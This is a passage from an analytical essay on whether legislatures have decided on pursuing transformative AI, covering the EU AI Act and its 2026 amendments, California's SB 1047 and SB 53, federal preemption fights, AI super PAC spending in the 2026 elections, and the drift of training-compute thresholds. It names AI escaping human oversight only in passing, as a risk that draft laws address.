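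The Act may also prevent national parliaments from deciding the question themselves. According to its first recital, it stops member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless it explicitly authorizes them to. A national parliament that wanted to ban superintelligence would have to show that this restriction did not apply. It might succeed, since the Act excludes most research before release and national security remains a national responsibility. But the uncertainty alone gives a government a reason to tell its parliament that the decision should be made at EU level.

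### The delays and new bans of 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk uses, such as analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, had been due to apply from August 2026 (Euronews, 2025). The Commission argued that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards were late.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and was the first formal amendment of the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Members who disliked the delay had a difficult choice, because rejecting it would have brought the rules into force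 without the standards.

In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, Soares and Jahangir (2026) quoted a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory who accused the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry" on deregulation. But the delay did not affect the duties on the most capable models, so it is poor evidence of an effort to keep the question of whether to pursue transformative AI off the agenda.

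The amendments also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and those that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission had proposed neither ban. Lawmakers added both after a public outcry about AI "nudification", though the bill was supposed to simplify the rules. Evidently Parliament and the Council can add a ban when both want one, even though the Commission controls proposals.

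The first ban covers supplying and using such systems, and the preamble specifies that it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. This limit is reasonable for image generators, since the same capability has many harmless uses. It also shows how established the Act's distinction between building a technology and selling it had become.

In September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned the European Parliament of the dangers of frontier AI. She said company heads thought it was time to slow down on models that improve themselves, and called for Europe to "pace the frontier." Yet the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the list of initiatives that accompanied her speech, included no bill on the subject. The Commission planned to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support the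 industry's own efforts. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines. He also asked what Europe would do about a system that could not be shown to remain under human control.

Soares reported that in an October debate on international rules for AI, several members of Parliament compared the risks to those of nuclear weapons. On 12 November Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution mainly about the use of AI in European institutions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reported that the resolution also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. Such an agreement might restrict superintelligence, but members did not vote on whether it should.

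Transformative AI also came up at a November meeting of the AI Board, a body of national officials that coordinates how member states apply the Act. Members heard a presentation on a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe", along with updates on autonomous vehicles and AI for small businesses (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Whether Parliament made a decision

Parliament's freedom to amend the Act is the best evidence that it made a decision. Members added rules for foundation models that the Commission had not proposed and tried to widen the bans. Any political group, or one-twentieth of the members, could have put an amendment to the full Parliament, so a hostile committee chair could not easily have stopped one.

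Leading members also knew that some people wanted to stop developing powerful AI, at least temporarily, but like Blumenthal in Washington, they preferred another response. In April 2023 Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led work on the Act together, and ten colleagues publicly answered the open letter asking for a pause. They thought some of its statements were alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. Instead of a pause, they proposed rules for foundation models and an international summit.

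Twelve members cannot decide for a parliament of 705, though, and there is no sign that the full Parliament ever voted on banning a class of models. The final vote showed that members preferred the Act to no Act. A member who wanted a ban on superintelligence would still have had good reason to vote for the Act.

The argument that the AI Act involved a nondecision rests on the form of the proposal. The Commission modelled the Act on the EU's product-safety laws, which set requirements that goods such as toys and lifts must meet before a company can sell them. The Act's main legal basis was Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonize national rules so that the single market works properly. Such laws address whether a product is safe enough to sell, and normally leave the manufacturer to decide whether to develop it.

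The Act's form as single-market law made a ban on building AI awkward but probably not impossible. The Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising in 2000 because it did too little for the single market, but in 2004 it upheld a ban on selling tobacco for oral use, which would have been a precedent for banning the sale of some AI models. In 2003 the EU used the same power to prohibit cosmetics companies from testing on animals within its territory. That prohibition is closer to a ban on building AI because it restricted how companies developed products. Parliament had pressed for it for years, supported by a large public campaign. In 2023 no campaign of that size was asking Parliament to ban superintelligence.

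A ban was also unlikely to pass the Council. If the Commission had opposed it, a single government could have blocked it during most of the procedure, and three of the largest member states were already objecting to milder rules. Members were also unsure that Europe could slow AI down. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that when von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI in 2026, sceptics pointed out that most leading developers were outside Europe. A legislator could sincerely prefer rules for models sold in Europe to a ban that American and Chinese companies would escape.

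Up to 2024, then, weak demand explains the lack of a vote more than suppression does. The Commission's choice of a product-safety law made it easier to overlook the question of whether to pursue transformative AI, but Parliament had not asked for a different kind of law and did not try to turn the Act into one.

The Commission's power over proposals matters more now that its president has endorsed slowing down. Parliament could ask the Commission to propose a law on whether companies may build superintelligence. The request would need the votes of 361 of the current 720 members, fewer than voted for the November resolution. If the Commission refused, this would be a clear case of a gatekeeper keeping the question from a vote. As of early December 2026, Parliament does not appear to have made such a request.

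## The campaign to stop American states from regulating AI

American states can make their own AI laws unless a federal law displaces them, which lawyers call preemption. Since 2025 the Trump administration, several large AI companies and their investors have been pressing for such a law. In agenda-setting terms, they are trying to close a venue. Advocates of regulation had turned to the states because Congress was passing so little, much as critics of nuclear power once turned to courts and licensing hearings.

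U.S. Steel took no open position in Gary, but this campaign has produced draft laws, recorded votes and spending reports, so it is a good case for testing whether industry can keep an issue off the agenda. It is a less direct test of why legislatures have not voted on whether to pursue transformative AI, because the state laws it targeted were about how companies develop and use the technology.

### California's SB 1047

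Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing. Any company doing business in California would have had to comply, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted, so the bill would have reached every leading American developer. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the final version required developers to:

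- write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely before starting to train it;
- keep a model off the market, and use it themselves only for training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as mass casualties;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

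The first two requirements could have stopped a developer from going ahead. A developer that did not know how to shut a model down could not legally have started training it. But developers would have made the first judgment about the risk themselves, and any developer that met the conditions could have built a model of any capability.

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction." The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, began with findings about California's lead in AI and the technology's benefits for medicine and wildfire forecasting. Like the US senators, the bill's supporters wanted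 safeguards for a technology they expected to arrive.

Wiener narrowed the bill in August. His amendments dropped a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division. Developers would submit an ordinary statement of compliance to the attorney general instead of certifying compliance under penalty of perjury. The state would no longer be able to seek penalties for poor safety practices unless they had caused harm or an imminent threat. One amendment made the bill stricter by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

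TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credited Anthropic with some of the changes to SB 1047. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* described the changes as the result of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, so he had a reason to present the concessions as improvements.

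CalMatters (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up investor Y Combinator still opposed the bill. They argued that its costs would hurt start-ups and that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to use. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed Democratic leaders in Congress among the opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk among the supporters. The industry was divided, but most of its largest companies opposed the bill.

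The Senate had first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. After the amendments, it passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate again by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. Opposition in the Senate grew even though the amendments had weakened the bill. The companies' campaign may have changed some votes, but most people also hadn't heard of the bill when the Senate voted in May.

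Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called for better evidence and objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might well be justified.

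The legislature could have overridden the governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate were enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short. The legislature had also not overridden a veto for more than forty years.

This was a decision rather than a nondecision, because a legislature debated and approved strict duties on developers, and an elected governor publicly rejected them and gave his reasons. Dahl's method would record a win for the companies that had asked for a veto, but it would not show whether they had persuaded Newsom. He had also heard from supporters, and his objection about smaller models was reasonable. His demand for evidence did favour the companies, intentionally or not, since they control much of the data, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025).

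Wiener brought the issue back to the same legislature within months. His next bill, SB 53, became the transparency act that Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office presented it in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) as a law that would both protect the public and encourage innovation. The act has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no compulsory outside audit. Wiener may have left these out because he expected another veto, which would be a clear example of anticipated reactions. Or he may simply have followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto, which had recommended concentrating on transparency.

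### How the moratorium passed the House

Opponents of SB 1047 said that AI should be left to the federal government because a patchwork of state laws would slow progress, according to Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024). Wiener thought that leaving it to the federal government would mean no binding rules for the companies. After the veto, he complained of "Congress's continuing paralysis" on technology, Legal Dive reported.

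In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to a large budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions, and it contained no federal rules to replace those laws.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The bill was more than 1,000 pages long and covered taxes, health care, immigration and much else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it. Changing her vote would have been enough to defeat the bill, though party leaders would probably have removed the moratorium or found another supporter.

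This kind of packaging can pass a measure that would not win a majority on its own. Suppose a member values the tax cuts in a bill at plus ten points and the moratorium at minus three. She votes for the bill because its total value to her is plus seven. If every member feels the same way, the moratorium passes unanimously, even though each would have voted against it separately.

To do this, leaders must be able to put the clause into a bill that members want and prevent a vote on removing it. House leaders could do both, because the majority sets the terms of debate for each major bill and had allowed no floor amendments. This is the opposite of negative agenda control, because the leaders were getting a measure through without a separate vote.

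Senate leaders had only the first power. Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The procedure excludes clauses with no real effect on the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition for states to receive certain federal broadband money. But the procedure also lets senators offer any number of amendments before the final vote.

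Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. By then 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment.

The total exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Even so, almost no one publicly defended the clause when the Senate voted on it separately, which is good evidence that it passed the House because it was part of a package, not because members supported the moratorium.

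### The defence bill, the executive order and the 2026 draft

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. The table shows the four main attempts up to June 2026.

| Date | Measure | Intended effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | No enforcement of most of them for ten years | Passed the House; Senate removed it |
| November–December 2025 | Annual defence bill | Preemption, in a form that leaders never settled | Leaders left it out |
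| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | Federal lawsuits against them, and pressure through broadband money | Signed by President Trump |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | No state laws on the development of AI models for three years | Published for comment |

The defence bill was an attractive place to put preemption because leaders of the two chambers agree on the final text in private before members vote on the whole bill. Preemption was more controversial than the Pentagon's committee on artificial general intelligence, which the bill also created, and House Republican leaders gave up on including it in early December after members of both parties and state officials objected.

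Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. It could not repeal any state law, but a legislator considering a new one now had to weigh the risk of a federal lawsuit.

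In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations to Congress. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), a critique by two former federal regulators, called them a series of "Congress should" statements that avoided the question of who would hold the companies accountable.

The Great American AI Act was a more serious attempt at a bargain. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft with four colleagues. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight while a company is using it internally. Breaking the safety rules could cost a developer up to $1 million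 a day.

In return, the states would lose the power to pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still regulate how people used one. The sponsors said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

The distinction between development and use matters because a law against building superintelligence would regulate development. Under the draft, California could have kept banning deepfakes but probably could not have banned training a superintelligent system. The 2025 moratorium was longer and broader, but the 2026 clause was aimed more precisely at laws that could settle whether to pursue transformative AI.

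The three-year limit may not have been firm. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year moratorium on state taxes on internet access, then extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor on state laws into "a federal ceiling." His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. Industry and labour groups also objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so it was not simply the companies' own bill.

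### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption have a respectable case. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. A large company can hire lawyers to follow them all, but a start-up may not be able to. If two states require different tests, or define the same term differently, a developer must meet the stricter rule or leave one of the states.

Models are also available across state lines as soon as anyone puts them online. Under SB 1047, California's legislators would have set rules for companies whose customers mostly live in other states and cannot vote in California. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states partly to deal with such problems. Courts are unlikely to solve them on their own, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mainly affected farmers in other states.

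The third argument is about competition with China. Supporters say that conflicting state rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on, and that individual states should not make decisions with such consequences for national security.

Some writers doubt the value of central regulation too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who act hastily and know little about a technology will depend on the dominant companies for advice, and so may write rules that suit those companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts pressure from other groups as well, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors whose work AI threatens. These are reasons to be as careful about a federal standard as about a state one.

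Counting bills also overstates the patchwork of state laws, because most bills never pass and many of those that do are about deepfakes or government purchasing. By June 2026 three states had laws on the safety of frontier models, and New York's governor had negotiated changes to make her state's law more like California's. Complying with three similar laws about publishing safety plans is a minor expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

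Someone who wants a vote on whether to pursue transformative AI might well agree that Congress should hold it, because if one state banned the training of superintelligence, the companies could move to another. But the 2025 moratorium would have removed the states' authority to regulate AI for ten years without Congress deciding anything in their place.

### Lobbying and the study by Wei and colleagues

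Lobbying on AI grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85 percent of them. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta reported more than $24 million in 2024, though that covered all its interests. These totals indicate effort and access but don't measure what the lobbyists achieved, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote went against much of the industry.

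Wei and colleagues tried to find out how the influence works by holding 17 interviews with anonymous experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staff member, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British organizations. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

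The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry might influence policy, and asked which mattered most for AI and what else belonged on the list. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled any disagreements. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). Only four experts named donations and gifts.

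Wei and colleagues cite Bachrach and Baratz, but they use "agenda-setting" for several different activities:

- Companies tell policymakers that regulation would lose the "AI arms race" with China.
- They hold workshops that draw attention to some risks and away from others.
- They publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for legislation.
- They move discussions into technical detail, where they know more than anyone else. A former congressional staff member compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

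The last of these, technical framing used as a tactic, could help explain why legislators discuss safety plans and thresholds more readily than whether to build a technology. However, the experts were not describing a case in which someone had kept that larger question from a vote.

The study has other limits. The count of 15 is the number of interviews in which experts treated agenda-setting as important, not a measure of how often it succeeded. The table shown to the experts listed agenda-setting, which probably made them more likely to mention it. People outside the companies may also overestimate how well the companies coordinate. The interviews took place before the fight over preemption, so they cannot explain its results.

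Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, in the sense of bending it to private ends against the public interest. They worried that this could happen, usually through weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the more familiar suspicion that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of what they classed as corporate capture in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common kind was spreading narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation." Supporters of preemption made the same argument in America, but they may also have believed it. Articles about disputes over regulation are also likely to feature complaints about lobbying.

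In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments to federal agencies on 40 possible AI rules to see whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society and government bodies supplied more research and legal sources. The public comment process on its own does not seem to be a major way for companies to capture regulators. Private meetings could be, but they leave no comparable record.

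### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, announced that it would spend heavily on the 2026 elections. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network favoured light regulation and a national standard that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the largest donors, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

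The model was Fairshake, a network of pro-cryptocurrency super PACs that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to help its friends and punish its critics. Such a network can influence legislators who never face its advertisements, if they believe it could target them next. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2023, when Andreessen and Horowitz's firm announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views and many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. U.S. Steel's reputation worked in much the same way in Gary.

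A rival network, Public First, supported stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the network $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

The largest contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Some of the ads against him attacked his former job at the data company Palantir instead of discussing AI policy.

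Bores came second to Micah Lasher. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) noted that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The result was therefore less of a success for Leading the Future than it looks. Bores's supporters also outspent the network by almost two to one, so it is hard to say that the network's money decided the race.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The table shows results from some of the closer November races, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

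| Race | Who spent, and on which side | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st, House | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Conceded |
| North Carolina 1st, House | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | $509,000 | Won primary, lost in November |
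| Florida 25th, House | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th, House | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd, House | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | $960,000 | Won primary, lost in November |
| Colorado 8th, House | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
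| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Won |

White's article gives a lower figure for the AI money behind Graham, nearly $4.1 million.

These results are weak evidence about AI as an election issue because Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and Republicans supported by either network tended to lose. High success rates would not have proved much either, because a group can improve its record by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

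The networks' spending choices are more informative. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had $34 million available in late October but had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent had used the industry's support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline." In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

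### Whether the campaign suppressed the issue

Bachrach and Baratz expected defenders of the existing order to act openly once they had lost control of an issue. The attempts at preemption fit this expectation well. SB 1047 had shown that a state legislature would vote for strict duties on developers, and the companies could not count on a governor's veto every time. Preemption also changes the rules about who may decide, which is a standard method of nondecision-making.

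By the end of 2026, the campaign had mostly failed to keep AI regulation off state agendas. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after Leading the Future announced itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the network had named Bores its first target. Illinois also adopted a frontier safety law. Bores thought the spending had made AI a more prominent issue, according to remarks to The Intercept that Bot Mutiny quoted in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He had an interest in saying so, but the Senate vote and the industry's retreat from close races support his claim.

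This is roughly what Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts. The moratorium did best in the House, where few members had noticed it. Its prospects got worse as governors, attorneys general and the press took an interest, although the companies had at least as much money as before.

The campaign may still have discouraged bills that nobody introduced. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported that groups on both sides were also spending on state races, where a modest sum has more effect. A state legislator who dropped a bill because of the executive order or the super PACs would not appear in any of these figures. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to interview legislators in states that considered frontier laws but did not pass them, and compare those states with similar ones that did. Until then, we can say only that the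 visible attempts at suppression were not very successful.

More publicity for AI regulation did not make state legislatures more likely to vote on whether to pursue transformative AI. The laws in California, New York and Illinois set conditions for developers but do not forbid any level of capability. Both sides in the preemption fight spent much of their effort on which government should write such rules. There is little sign that state legislators tried to ban superintelligence and that the companies stopped them, so weak demand for a ban explains the absence of a state vote better than the campaign does. If a state legislature considers such a ban, a clause like the one in the Great American AI Act would matter far more than it did in June 2026, because a federal law could block the ban even if the state's voters wanted it.

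## Computing thresholds in law and the speed of AI development

Congress could pass a law that stops California from regulating frontier AI. Even without one, California's rules could lose much of their effect because the technology changes while the text stays the same. This is called policy drift, and it leaves little trace in voting records because it requires no vote.

AI laws are unusually exposed to drift because several of them rely on a single threshold for the computing used to train a model. The strictest duties do not apply to models below it. Legislators set the threshold once, but developers keep learning to build more capable models with less computing.

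### How a law changes while its text stays the same

The best-known account of drift, Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), defines it as "changes in the operation or effect of policies" that happen without significant changes in their structure. Other scholars had concluded that American social programmes survived the attacks of the 1980s and 1990s largely intact. Hacker agreed that most of the rules had stayed the same, but argued that they protected people from fewer of the risks they faced because jobs and families had become less secure.

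Hacker's clearest example began in 1974, when Congress passed a law on pensions and other workplace benefits. A clause that hardly anyone noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Insurers ran most plans at the time, so the clause seemed minor. Companies then rushed to set up exempt plans, and states that wanted to extend health coverage could not regulate them. From then on, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause. Hacker thinks they did so fairly easily because they lobbied well, the subject was complicated and American institutions favour the status quo.

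Updating a federal law requires majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature, but a single committee chair may be able to block the update. Its opponents may never have to defend their position in a vote, which is why Hacker connects drift with Bachrach and Baratz's work.

Hacker also uses "drift" for gaps that nobody intended, but only deliberate drift resembles a nondecision. To distinguish it from ordinary lag, it helps to ask whether people knew about the gap and whether anyone resisted closing it. Suppose the quarry town requires an inspection before any blast that uses more than 600 kilograms of explosive. A new explosive does the same work with 100 kilograms, so the inspector stops coming. This is lag if the council has not heard of the new explosive, but deliberate drift if a councillor proposes a lower limit and the company persuades the clerk to leave it off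 the order paper.

### Where legislators drew the line

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and lawmakers have used the total as a rough measure of how capable the model will be. The number 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests |
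| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Transparency reports, and a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Safety plans and incident reports |

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. This was an open, formal change of policy, so it is not an example of drift.

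The amount of computing used in training is a convenient test because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Under the statutory text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, officials who review the definitions are to look for ones that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify.

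### Frontier models below the threshold

Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses many of its best models. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that better algorithms had produced much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

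SB 53's computing total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Anthropic's total does too, according to the forum post backslashN's Shortform (2026). The comparison therefore seems fair, although a reply to the post noted that the company's largest models might still exceed 10²⁶.

A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer under SB 53. But its transparency reports and safety framework must cover only the models above the threshold. The law therefore did not require either to cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, regardless of what Anthropic chose to publish.

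McCandlish also said that relying on the threshold had left one incident outside the rules. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, lists it as a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. Even a lower threshold might not have covered it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that most of the incidents developers must report cause death, injury or catastrophic harm.

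### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly developers are reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To measure the effect of extra computing, they compared models within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta had used the same algorithms and data within each family but different amounts of computing. The researchers attributed the improvement in leading models that extra computing did not explain to better algorithms.

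Their model is C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit of extra computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

An improvement of sixfold a year compounds to 6 × 6 × 6, or 216-fold, over three years. A result that took 10²⁶ operations would then take about 4.6 × 10²³, far below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, however. For leading models it ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and a second method that followed the most efficient models gave ninefold.

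| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | Never |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| Ninefold | 1.4 × 10²³ | 13 months |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate for three years and is equally fast for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test the second assumption, and it may be wrong. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. If so, reproducing the result would take more than 4.6 × 10²³ operations. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues left out models trained on a stronger model's outputs, a shortcut that can reduce the computing needed for the final run. Test scores are also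 an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is.

A ban could become outdated in the same way. If a legislature prohibited training runs above 10²⁶ operations to prevent some dangerous capability, a developer might reach that capability three years later with a legal run that used less than a hundredth as much computing. The forum post raised a similar worry about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One reply was that whether the worry is justified depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody knows.

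A fixed threshold can also become too broad. The law firm Orrick pointed out in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more developers may cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper and investment grows. A company that uses computing inefficiently could then face reporting duties for an unremarkable model, while a more efficient competitor with a better model would not.

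### Whether California's threshold has drifted

California's legislators knew that the computing threshold would go out of date. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power over which developers the law covered. In September 2025, legislators replaced that power with an annual report by the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes to the legislature.

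The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that industry lobbying had weakened the law. A reasonable argument for the change is that the scope of a law is a basic political choice, and the attorney general would have both set and enforced it. But the change also means that opponents can prevent a lower threshold just by blocking a bill.

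Companies usually keep secret how much computation they use in training, so legislators had less chance to learn how large the gap had become. According to IT之家, Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and from June 2026 it recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. It revealed only in December, after California's 2026 legislative session had ended, that most of its own new models fell below 10²⁶.

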